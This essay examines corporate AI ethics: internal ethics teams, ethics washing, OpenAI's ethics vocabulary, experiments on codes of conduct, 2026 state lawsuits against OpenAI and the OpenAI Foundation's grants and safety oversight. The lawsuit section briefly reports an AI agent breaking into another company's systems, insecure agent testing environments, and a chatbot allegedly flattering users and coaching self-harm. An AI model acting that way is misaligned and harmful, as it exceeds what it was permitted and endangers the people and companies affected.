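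Shared tools also helped. An ethics team typically built a metric for one product, tested it there and then adapted it for any team to use. Some teams added fairness or toxicity metrics to the company's ordinary testing platform, where engineers could see them next to the business results. Others built central filters for harmful content. One product manager planned to extend the work done for 20 high-priority products to every product in the company.

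A shared filter can reduce a harm directly, while a shared metric only makes it easier to see. With either one, ethics staff do not have to find a sympathetic colleague in every team. Both work less well for new kinds of products, which may need tests that nobody has built yet.

A particular executive who backed an ethics team could give it money, staff, and support in disagreements with product teams about what to fix before launch. Ahlawat and colleagues think this backing matters more for new procedures than for technical tools. Ethics engineers can build a tool with one willing product team, but only senior leaders can make every team go through a review.

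The disadvantage is that an executive can leave, lose interest or need to cut costs. One participant said the work of ethics teams "really can be wiped out overnight". Several participants had lost their jobs in layoffs by the time the research was finished. One company dismissed a senior ethics employee and relied informally on a volunteer to continue some of the work.

Wang and colleagues describe a smaller compromise, which one participant called a "time-box". The product team delays its launch by a fixed number of weeks and must show that it is working on the ethics problem during that time. Teams accept this because they know when the delay will end. But a team can make a real effort without solving the problem, which leaves users no better off.

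These accounts don't prove that reviews, tools or executive support cause companies to make safer products, because a company that already takes ethics seriously is more likely to adopt all of them. Still, participants at different companies credited the same things, and there is a plausible reason why each would help.

### The personal cost of raising objections

Without a required process, somebody has to decide to speak up. This problem predates the current boom in generative AI. According to Ahlawat and colleagues' summary, *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova and colleagues, 2021) identified weak, unaccountable decision-making and a reactive, haphazard choice of projects as major obstacles to AI ethics work.

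Ali and colleagues call ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to build support for their work through persuasion and personal relationships. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, said she needed engineers' help but could not message them too often. Another interviewee, Dave, would find out who had the most influence in a team before presenting his results to it. The response to a problem could therefore depend on who raised it and with whom.

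Reorganisations are frequent, and an ethics worker who has spent months winning a manager's trust may have to start again with someone new. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out what his colleagues had already tried.

Objecting can also damage a career. Companies often judge employees by whether they meet launch dates and improve business metrics, so a person who delays a product for a good reason may look like a poor performer. Dave started the AI ethics work at his previous company, but left because he expected to eventually discover a serious problem close to a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without protection.

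Interviewees thought people from marginalised groups faced more of this risk. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that people who had experienced discrimination were often the most committed to the work. She felt she had to speak up when she saw something terrible happening, but also stay diplomatic when colleagues were hostile. Wang and colleagues add that many companies have only one responsible AI team, so someone who gets on badly with its manager can't easily transfer to another.

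Some people's reluctance to be interviewed may be a sign of this risk. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or privacy concerns. The study may therefore have missed some of the worst experiences. It may also have missed people who had little to complain about and saw no reason to take part.

Four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without specialising in ethics. One of them, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethics problems rarely came up because the company was "well-managed". Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible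 AI team at their company. This sample is far too small to represent the industry, but the answers suggest that few of the people building a company's products may know of its ethics team, even when the team is well known to the public.

### Why appearing responsible can pay better

Wang and colleagues conclude that the incentives often favour ethics washing over substantial work. One participant explained that AI companies compete to look responsible, but nobody agrees on how much a responsible company has to do. So a company can claim the advantage without doing very much. It might reward its ethics staff for substantial work if customers could tell that work apart from empty promises.

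Companies may be criticised even for real work on responsible AI. Another participant's company was doing such work but was afraid to discuss it or make it visible, in case journalists criticised the attempt. If such fear is common, outsiders will misjudge some companies by assuming that those that say more about responsible AI also do more.

Two participants were more hopeful, and thought that empty gestures could create opportunities for real action. For instance, an employee asking for resources can point out that the chief executive has publicly praised rigour and quality.

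The study included questions about past successes, so it probably covers successful strategies more fully than failed ones. Two of its three authors also worked for a company in the responsible AI business, which benefits when other companies take the subject seriously. But all the participants had some insight into how their companies set priorities, and four were managers or executives, so they were closer to the decisions than most of the ethics staff in the other interviews. Their account of the incentives is plausible, though nobody measured what any company gained from making a promise or lost by keeping one.

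### What research from 2025 and 2026 adds

These interviews describe companies in 2022 and 2023, and ethics work has since become more professional. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people working in the industry, all published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many developers had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had were often acting on their own initiative or reacting to a public incident. Studies published since 2023 more often describe specialised jobs, established testing procedures and internal audits. At some companies, good documentation is now one of the targets managers use to judge employees.

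The review found that practitioners still often lack training and support from their organisations. In regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, companies made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided people with the expertise to do it. This qualifies the finding that law is the strongest argument, because a legal requirement can make companies schedule a test without ensuring that the test is good.

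Most of these studies relied on asking practitioners about their work, mainly in interviews, and only two of the 161 included a controlled experiment. The review is therefore much stronger evidence that procedures have spread than that products have improved. The research also concentrates on Western countries, and only nine papers included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field from the inside, but their employer has an interest in how the field looks.

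Developers do not always take ethics procedures seriously. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed meetings at one technology organisation from April to November 2023. Its governance team had written templates and training materials and coached data scientists in using them. The data scientists mostly ignored the material or did the minimum. One skipped the sections on fairness, and one team filled in the forms after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that the project had none.

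Ethics staff may design the tests and forms, but they don't always control measurement, because they often depend on developers to describe what a system does and whom it might affect. If the developers think the rules apply only to other people's models, the ethics team may never learn that there is something to measure.

Nahar and colleagues suspected that familiar news stories about racism and sexism in AI had led developers to think other projects were harmless. They used a language model to write surprising stories about harms that each developer's own system might cause. In one example, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The system gives low priority to a lift that only one disabled employee uses, and he gets trapped in it.

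In a test of the stories, 29 practitioners first looked for possible harms in their own projects without help, then did a second task after reading either the surprising stories or more ordinary ones. The average time spent rose from 7.5 minutes to 8.3 with ordinary stories, and from 5.4 minutes to 16.6 with surprising ones. Participants who read the surprising stories found an average of 1.4 new categories of harm, compared with 0.3 in the other group. One man who worked on code generation first said that his field caused very little social harm. After reading the stories, he agreed that his system might work less well on code written by people who don't use English.

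The experiment shows that a lack of interest can change, at least during an hour with a researcher. It doesn't show that people would react the same way to their tenth story, or that the products changed. Nine participants answered a survey two months later. The six who had read the surprising stories reported improvements such as stricter data checks, but people who had changed something may have been more likely to reply.

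It therefore matters who does the work. *Implementing AI ethics in practice and the question of 'who?'*, a case study of three companies, describes the role of different employees as an underexplored part of the problem. If specialists do everything, developers can assume that ethics is somebody else's job, but developers who have no training or interest fill in forms carelessly, as Nahar and colleagues saw. A company probably needs both groups, along with someone who has the authority to settle their disagreements.

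Evidence from Britain is more favourable. For *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (2025), Maile, Brooks and colleagues interviewed 30 employees of five digital technology businesses, from junior staff to senior directors, in 2021 and 2022. The employees said that company values could encourage moral conduct when people believed in them and acted on them. However, the researchers approached the companies through their directors or human resources departments, so businesses with a poor ethical culture could easily decline to take part. The study also concerns how employees behave in general, and a company with considerate staff can still release a harmful product.

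Most of the interviews took place before AI developers adopted their current safety frameworks. A published threshold could give staff an argument almost as strong as a law, since they could point to a promise the company had already made, but it might not give them the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rules, under which the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can overrule the safety advisers and also decides how much to spend on implementing the framework. The evaluation scores OpenAI's decision protocols at 75%, largely because they make clear who decides and on what basis.

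## Ethics as public communication

Companies write most of their ethics statements for people outside the company. They use principles pages, annual responsibility reports, announcements of senior appointments and executives' speeches to tell customers, recruits and legislators what sort of company they are dealing with. These can be accurate and useful, but they can also be the only part of an ethics programme that a company finishes, because it can publish them without any product team's agreement.

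### What a company gains from its statements

Customers usually can't inspect an AI model. A hospital or bank that buys one has to rely partly on what the developer tells it about testing and safeguards, and a member of the public has even less information. A detailed ethics policy gives the buyer something to ask about. Even a vague one can be reassuring, because it suggests that somebody at the company has thought about the problem.

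Ethics statements also help companies attract and keep staff. An engineer who is uneasy about AI may be more willing to join a company that seems to share the concern. Appointing ethicists helps too. The consultancy KPMG listed "AI ethicist" among the top five AI hires that companies needed in 2019. A company benefits from a well-known ethicist's reputation as soon as it announces the appointment, before the ethicist has reviewed any products.

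The third benefit is political, because a company that already has its own rules can argue that legislation is unnecessary or premature, and can lobby against a bill while publicly supporting the values behind it. It is hard to tell how often this works, because nobody can observe the law that would otherwise have passed.

Speeches take the least effort of these statements and are the least reliable guide to what a company will do. Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported from the 2019 World Economic Forum in Davos that business leaders praised "human-centered AI" in public but privately told other managers, consultants and investors that they were racing to automate their own workforces. The two positions can be compatible, since a company can automate jobs in a considerate way, but employees who heard only the public version would have had a poor idea of what their employers planned.

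### Why the statement can become the end product

Suppose a company decides to announce that it tests its AI systems for bias. The ethics team writes a draft, lawyers remove anything risky, designers build a web page, and the chief executive mentions it at a conference. They have all done their jobs without anyone having to decide which systems the promise covers, what counts as failing the test, or who would delay a launch if a system failed.

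Product decisions need the product team's cooperation, which ethics staff often can't get. A report, by contrast, has a publication date, a budget and a department that wants it finished. Ethics staff who keep losing arguments about launches can still produce a good report, and their executives can show it to the board as evidence of progress.

Economists who study signalling point out that a signal separates sincere companies from insincere ones only if it costs the insincere ones more. Publishing a page of AI principles costs both about the same. Refusing to sell a profitable product is much better evidence of sincerity, but companies often do this quietly, if at all, and outsiders may never hear of it.

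Writing a report can still lead to real work. Staff who have to state how many systems they reviewed must first count them, and may discover that some teams skipped the review. Once the company has published a figure, readers can compare it with next year's. Specific claims work best for this, but a cautious communications department is also most likely to remove them.

### Machinewashing

Some critics call this kind of publicity "machinewashing", meaning a strategy of misleading people, through communication or action, about how ethical an organisation's AI is. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which the biologist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet when the hotels mainly wanted to cut their laundry bills.

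A company can mislead with words, for instance by calling a system "trustworthy" without saying what it can be trusted to do. IBM advertised that its Watson system was "helping doctors outthink cancer, one patient at a time", a claim critics cite as inaccurate. Images can also mislead, as when Sophia, a celebrity humanoid robot, gave audiences and policymakers an exaggerated impression of what AI could do.

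Misleading omissions are harder to spot than false statements. A company might publish the tests its model passed and leave out those it failed, which gives a false impression even though every sentence in the report is true. Machinewashing also includes open or covert lobbying and symbolic actions, such as setting up an ethics board that never produces a meaningful result. Some critics include corporate funding of university research on AI ethics, because they say it lets companies influence which questions academics ask.

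False claims about AI ethics are harder to catch than the false environmental claims known as greenwashing. An oil spill is visible, but someone denied a loan by a biased system may never learn that it was biased. Developers can also change a product with a software update, which may make a previously true claim false. Environmental groups and regulators have had decades to develop ways of checking green claims, and fewer such organisations exist for AI.

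The main point that machinewashing adds to the idea of ethics washing is that the product itself can mislead. A chatbot that imitates human warmth may give users a false idea of what they are talking to, even if the company's principles page describes the chatbot accurately.

Defining machinewashing as a strategy implies intent, so the concept misses sincere but broken promises, as do intention-based definitions of ethics washing. The concept is also very broad. Lobbying against a badly drafted law, for example, is misleading only if the company hides what it is doing or contradicts what it has told the public.

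### How often OpenAI writes about ethics

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) studies OpenAI's language, using 424 articles from the company's website and 180 research publications that its staff wrote or co-wrote, dated from December 2015 to July 2025. The researchers counted words with software, grouped related phrases to find common themes, and read the passages that mentioned ethics.

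Only 16 of the web articles, or 3.8%, contained any form of the word "ethics", including "ethical" and "unethical". Eleven of them used it once, and none used it more than three times. In 2024, the word and its variants appeared seven times on the website, while "safe" and "safety" together appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times.

The article with the most mentions of ethics announced the appointment of Scott Schools as OpenAI's chief compliance officer. It used the word "ethics" only to describe his previous job as chief ethics and compliance officer at Uber. Most of the other mentions were stock phrases such as "ethical standards".

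OpenAI's article tags did not closely match the text. Only seven of the 52 research articles tagged "Ethics & Safety" on its website mentioned ethics in the body, as did three of the 38 news articles tagged "Safety".

Research publications mentioned ethics more often. The word or a variant appeared in 31 of the 180 (17.2%), though usually no more than three times. The most mentions were in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), with 12, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), with 11, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), with nine. OpenAI wrote two of these three with outside organisations. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic partners and readers give a company more reason to discuss ethics explicitly. That is plausible, but all three publications predate ChatGPT, so OpenAI's priorities may simply have changed.

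The researchers report finding "significant ethics washing", but their evidence doesn't support this. The study measured only what OpenAI wrote and didn't examine any models, tests or release decisions. Since OpenAI rarely mentions ethics, a charge of ethics washing would also have to cover its claims about safety.

Those claims may refer to real work. A company that runs more safety tests will probably write more about them. An article about preventing a chatbot from encouraging suicide deals with a serious ethical problem even if it never uses the word "ethics", and a count of that word would also miss an article about racial bias that used "fairness" instead. But OpenAI could also have used "safety" hundreds of times without making anything safer, and word counts can't distinguish that from real work.

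The figures are also weak evidence of a change over time. Wilfley and colleagues write that OpenAI "increasingly omits an ethics vocabulary", but mentions of ethics had never been common on its website, and they peaked in 2024, at seven. References to safety and risk increased, though some of the increase could come from OpenAI publishing more, since these are yearly totals. There is also no comparison with another AI company, so OpenAI's pattern might be unusual or ordinary.

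The study is more convincing about which subjects OpenAI publicises. Wilfley and colleagues argue that talk of safety favours technical staff and compliance experts over social scientists and the communities a product affects. The word "safety" fits a model that helps someone build a weapon better than one that works as intended and puts people out of work. If a company uses the word for almost everything, readers may not notice which subjects are missing. Researchers would have to look at the company's products and staffing to find out whether it has neglected those subjects in practice.

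### Whether reading a code of ethics changes developers' decisions

A statement written for outsiders might still influence the people who build the products. Employees could learn from it what their managers consider acceptable, or use it as a reason to refuse an improper instruction. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the simplest version of this idea. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for people who work in computing, intends its code to be a basis for ethical decisions.

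The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years of experience. Each imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version, and gave them a link to the full text.

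Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios, choosing one of two actions or answering that they were unsure. The scenarios covered subjects such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. Several came from dilemmas programmers had described in an online forum. One resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which its engineers wrote software that reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test.

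The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or for professionals. In the scenario based on Volkswagen, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. The result didn't change when the researchers left out students who had barely looked at the code.

This experiment can't rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only a large difference, of very roughly 25 to 30 percentage points in a single scenario. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced significant results, and that they measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. Because the comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, the experiment shows only that a detailed code had no detectable advantage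 over a one-line statement about ethical culture, not that codes have no effect.

Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results. Several found that people who had a code of ethics made fewer unethical decisions. Others found no significant effect, including the study of business students on which McNamara and colleagues modelled their own.

Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) later ran a randomised trial with 225 computing students and professionals, reported in *Codes of ethics in IT*. Seeing a multimedia presentation of the 2018 ACM code also made no measurable difference to how participants answered ethical dilemmas or questions about their own morality. The researchers describe their presentation as passive and recommend testing more active ways of teaching a code.

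One possible reason is that codes are too general. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of an article by Jan Gogoll and colleagues, codes can barely guide software developers' ethical decisions. A developer told to avoid harm still has to work out whether keeping a user's location for 30 days is harmful. Another possibility is that participants already knew the ethical answer in most scenarios, and those who chose differently had reasons a code doesn't address.

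McNamara and colleagues did find that students who knew about a related news story answered differently. None of the 19 who recognised the Volkswagen scandal in the scenario would have written the software. Knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, so students who followed the news may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which developers found more possible harms after reading surprising stories about their own systems. A specific example of something going wrong may help a developer more than a general rule.

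These experiments tested a professional society's code, with no manager, deadline or penalty involved. They did not test what happens when a company trains its staff in a code and disciplines people who break it. But there is little experimental support for expecting engineers to make better decisions because their company publishes principles and emails them to staff.

### Bietti's case against ethics as publicity

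The legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) argues in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that using ethics for publicity is wrong for a reason besides its ineffectiveness. She regards ethics as a form of inquiry in which people examine what they are doing and remain open to concluding that they should stop. In her view, this inquiry has value in itself, apart from any benefit to the organisation that pays for it.

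A company that uses ethics as publicity has usually made its decision before it asks for ethical advice. It might ask a panel of philosophers how to make facial recognition fairer, but not whether it should sell facial recognition to the police. Even if the panel gives good advice and the company follows it, the company has used the philosophers' reputation to suggest that it considered whether to sell to the police, though it never let them discuss that question.

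Bietti also argues that companies have used the language of ethics to support self-regulation, so that they keep making decisions that legislators might otherwise have made. Even an excellent internal code lets the company decide what the code covers and when it changes.

Someone who cares mainly about results could object that motives and openness don't matter much if users are better off. A company that improves its medical chatbot to win good press has still improved it. Bietti's view is compatible with this, but it implies that the company has left out something that will matter if the right answer is to withdraw the chatbot.

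Bietti also warns critics against "ethics bashing", her term for treating all ethics as public relations. People who are tired of empty principles may start to see moral philosophy as a rival to political organising, or dismiss it as the hobby of academics who know nothing about practice. Bietti thinks these attitudes repeat the companies' mistake of reducing ethics to boards, codes and press releases.

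Critics need moral reasoning too. To argue that a company should have delayed a product, they have to explain why the harm to some users outweighed the benefit to others. Lawmakers would have to make the same judgement. If critics rejected ethics altogether, they could show that a company had broken its promise, but not that the promise was worth making.

### When talk can pull conduct along

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen (2013) argue that announcing an ideal a company has not yet reached can help it improve. They therefore do not think a difference between what a company says about social responsibility and what it does is necessarily bad, though most critics would call such talk hypocritical.

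One argument for announcing ethical commitments before meeting them is that speaking is a kind of action. When a chief executive promises that every model will go through an independent review, the promise changes what people expect. Employees and journalists can then hold the company to it, which they couldn't do if the company announced only what it had already achieved.

This argument is about what talk can do, not how often companies improve. The research on executives' pay plans, described earlier, suggests the opposite effect, since plans that companies adopted but never used helped to deter stronger reforms. A promise can create pressure for change if people treat it as something the company still has to fulfil, but it can remove that pressure if they take it as proof that the company has dealt with the problem.

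Whether a company acts on its public statements about ethics probably depends on whether anyone can safely complain. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2017) argue for a "license to critique", people's freedom to challenge a standard while the organisation is putting it into practice. An ethics employee who risks her career by quoting the chief executive's speech back at him lacks that freedom, and the speech is less likely to lead to action.

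The defence of aspirational talk applies to stated aims, not to false claims about current practice. A company that says "We aim to test every model for bias by next year" admits that it isn't doing so yet and gives readers a date on which to ask. "We test our models for bias" describes the present, and is false if the tests don't exist. Some companies kept their public pledges and others abandoned theirs when keeping them became expensive, so the theory needs testing case by case.

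### Safety statements as evidence in court

A company's statements can also bind it legally, even if it did not intend them to. US law prohibits businesses from deceiving consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, has long considered a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. State laws vary, but many take a similar approach.

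Courts generally excuse vague boasting, which lawyers call puffery, because reasonable people don't rely on it. A statement like "We care about safety" would be hard to prove false, but "We tested this product with children in mind before release" is a factual claim, and a state can demand the test records.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts. According to the Associated Press report *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Fortune, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, while undermining safety to make money. They say the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others.

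Arizona's suit shows how these complaints become legal claims. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, divides it into five parts. Three concern deception:

- OpenAI allegedly made false statements about safety, human oversight, the product's suitability for teenagers, and its app store ratings.
- It allegedly hid its use of design features that make users dependent, such as a humanlike manner and a habit of flattering people.
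- It allegedly failed to secure the environments in which it tests AI agents, and concealed from consumers the hacking incidents that resulted.

The other two parts concern unfairness, a separate offence. Arizona says that OpenAI designed a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks, and that the product gives unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.

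The states want financial penalties, the deletion of data, and court orders that could stop OpenAI from testing advanced AI until it meets specific safeguards. A false statement on a website could therefore change what the company is allowed to build. The evidence so far includes chat logs and accounts from whistleblowers, and Zweifel-Keegan calls it limited.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. In an earlier Associated Press report, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the company said that users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian, and that its teen version has safeguards designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. It also said that outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour, and that teenagers spend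 less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

On the hacking allegations, OpenAI said it was reviewing what it calls "misaligned models". It said it had found nothing close to an incident discovered in July, in which an AI agent broke into another AI company's systems.

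Much of this reply concerns what OpenAI does now. As Fortune notes, all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Even if they do, OpenAI's earlier statements could have been false when it made them. The states also doubt that the current version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of its protections don't work as intended. The average time teenagers spend on ChatGPT gives little information about the heaviest users, who may face the most risk.

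The eight cases are at an early stage, and as of early December 2026 there appear to be no reports of a ruling on whether OpenAI deceived anyone. Florida's case suggests they may move slowly. The state sued on 1 June, and in September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in late October (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

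The Florida Attorney General's Office opened its *Complaint* (2026) by citing a web page that OpenAI had written to reassure parents, and responding, "Not so." Federal investigators have also reportedly sought companies' public messaging. On the day of the eight lawsuits, the FTC reportedly demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their marketing, as well as their security incidents and safeguards.

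These are accusations, and the people making them have political interests. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, who have recently brought many cases against technology companies over harm to children. But similar lawsuits have already changed products. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, which included stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

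If the states win, other companies may respond by making their statements true or by making them vaguer, since vague statements are harder to prove false. Vaguer statements would deprive customers and employees of the details most useful to them. Vagueness would offer less protection against Arizona's unfairness claims, which concern the product's design and testing and would apply even if OpenAI had published nothing about safety.

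## Social responsibility projects that run beside the products

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) projects are harder to criticise than publicity because the company pays for something other people can use, such as a medical dataset or a flood warning.

Like a published statement, a charitable grant doesn't need the product team's agreement. The company pays for it from a separate budget and usually hires people with a background in charity to run it. These staff may hear from a school or clinic that a chatbot gives bad advice, but they can't delay its next version.

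The benefits of a grant are also easier to show than those of a delayed release. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), which announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, includes photographs of community groups, including dancers on a stage. Nobody can photograph the people a delayed release protected, and any count of them would be a guess.

### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

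Several AI companies run charitable programmes, including Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, is unusual because it controls OpenAI's business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, that business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The foundation kept control of it and a stake of about 26%.

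That stake has made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that a tax filing obtained by The New York Times valued the Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year. This was a small share of its holdings, but it had started the year with only about $14 million on hand, and most of its new wealth was in shares of the company.

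The giving has since grown quickly. In March 2026 Bret Taylor, the chair, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. The money would go to life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and the economy, community programmes, and "AI resilience", meaning preparing society for the problems that advanced AI causes. Part of it would count towards an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

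Some of the largest grants are for science. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in funding for datasets that researchers can share. One project, OpenADMET, will test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs and distributes a drug. If it can, drug developers could drop unpromising candidates earlier. This is a sensible use of charitable money, because a company might never pay for data that would also benefit its competitors.

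The People-First AI Fund makes smaller grants to local organisations. Its first round, in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 of them, and another $9.5 million followed, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The $50 million announced in October 2026 averages about $307,000 per organisation. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, for example, is trying out AI tools to help with intake and materials in several languages.

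There are few results so far, which is reasonable because most of the grants are less than a year old. The most impressive results in the October announcement come from the Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina. It used AI for office work while helping schools double their revenue from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, and triple the number of students receiving mental health services. The institute achieved this before the new grant, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from AI rather than from the institute's other help.

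The Foundation calls the fund "product-agnostic" because grantees can use any company's AI tools or none. This makes the fund less like marketing, but it also means the grants have little connection to OpenAI's products. If a tenants' group found that ChatGPT gave wrong advice about evictions, it could switch to another tool, but its grant would not oblige OpenAI to fix the problem.

Other grants may help AI companies find customers. In October 2026 the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation announced a $50 million partnership to help cities use advanced AI in public services. The partnership could greatly benefit residents as well as the companies that sell the AI.

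Taylor's plan included work on jobs and the economy. The OpenAI Foundation's website now lists three priority programmes, and this is not one of them: life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. The Foundation may still fund work on jobs under another heading. But even a generous retraining programme would not stop OpenAI from automating the same jobs at the same speed.

### Whether research grants reach the product

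OpenAI also gives money directly, and some of these donations have no more influence on its products than the Foundation's grants to community groups. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a £1 million donation to The King's Trust, a British youth charity, to help up to 25,000 young people build AI skills for work over 18 months. If the programme reaches that target and the donation covers the whole cost, it will spend £40 a person. The number who find work would be a better measure of success than the number who take part.

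Research grants are more promising, because researchers can find something wrong with a product. That month the company also pledged $2 million to a research network on children and AI. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* says the money will help develop tools for measuring risks and opportunities, and so "inform safer products". This would connect the grant to product decisions only loosely, since product teams have often done nothing about the measurements their own companies' ethics staff gave them.

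A larger OpenAI programme offers $5 million for research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a post on the blog SmarterArticles, criticises its timing. Applications opened on 8 September 2026, three weeks after OpenAI started releasing ChatGPT for Teens, and grant decisions were due by 13 November. The findings would therefore come too late to influence the launch.

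This criticism is only partly fair. The teen version added restrictions, such as quiet hours and notifications to parents about high-risk conversations, and OpenAI moved users into it if its software judged them to be under 18. Waiting several years for research would have left those teenagers with fewer protections. The criticism applies better to the earlier decision to let teenagers use a general chatbot before anyone had properly studied the effects.

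OpenAI has also tried to protect the research from its own influence. Reviewers score proposals partly on whether the findings would be trustworthy even if they were bad for AI companies. That should help researchers report their results honestly, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to acting on them, for example by changing a popular feature of the teen version if a study finds it harmful.

A company can also pay outsiders to examine its products. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems in a secure environment on its premises. The assessors look for faults in the core products, so this isn't CSR in the sense used here, but they still need someone at OpenAI to act on what they find.

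### A charity that can stop a release

The OpenAI Foundation's grants give it no power over releases, but its Safety and Security Committee can require mitigations or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the conditions on which the state's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, including that the committee stay within the nonprofit.

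The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that its work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues". Fortune (2025) reported that these could include a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. Kolter testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others, according to a September update by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. The public doesn't know which models these were or what the committee was worried about.

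So the Foundation has influenced product decisions through oversight, not its giving. It has put much more visible effort into the giving. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had hired several people for grantmaking and general operations, but found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time. In August the Foundation advertised more than 20 jobs, and those it highlighted included heads of its Alzheimer's programme and grant operations. It may have unannounced oversight staff, and in September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined its board and the committee.

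Most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI's equity, so anything that makes the company less valuable also leaves the Foundation with less to give away. The Delaware conditions partly deal with this by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could still reason that launching a profitable model would serve it by helping to pay for medical research.

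Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, says outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Grants are easy to verify, but knowing why the committee asked for those two delays would be more useful for judging the products.

### How good works and harm might be related

A company that gives generously might also cause harm, or might cause less of it, for several reasons. It may use social responsibility projects as insurance, building goodwill so that customers and investors forgive it when something goes wrong. It may give to atone for harm it has already caused. Good works may also act as a moral licence, making people feel freer to do something bad because they have done something good. The most favourable explanation is good management, in which a well-run company looks after both its communities and its products.

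These explanations are hard to tell apart in a single case. OpenAI pledged its $2 million for research on children in November 2026, a month after eight states sued it over ChatGPT's safety. The timing makes the pledge look like penance or insurance against the next lawsuit, although the Foundation had named children and young people as a priority in March, before any of those suits. Researchers need data on many companies to find a pattern, and the studies that have looked for one are not about AI companies.

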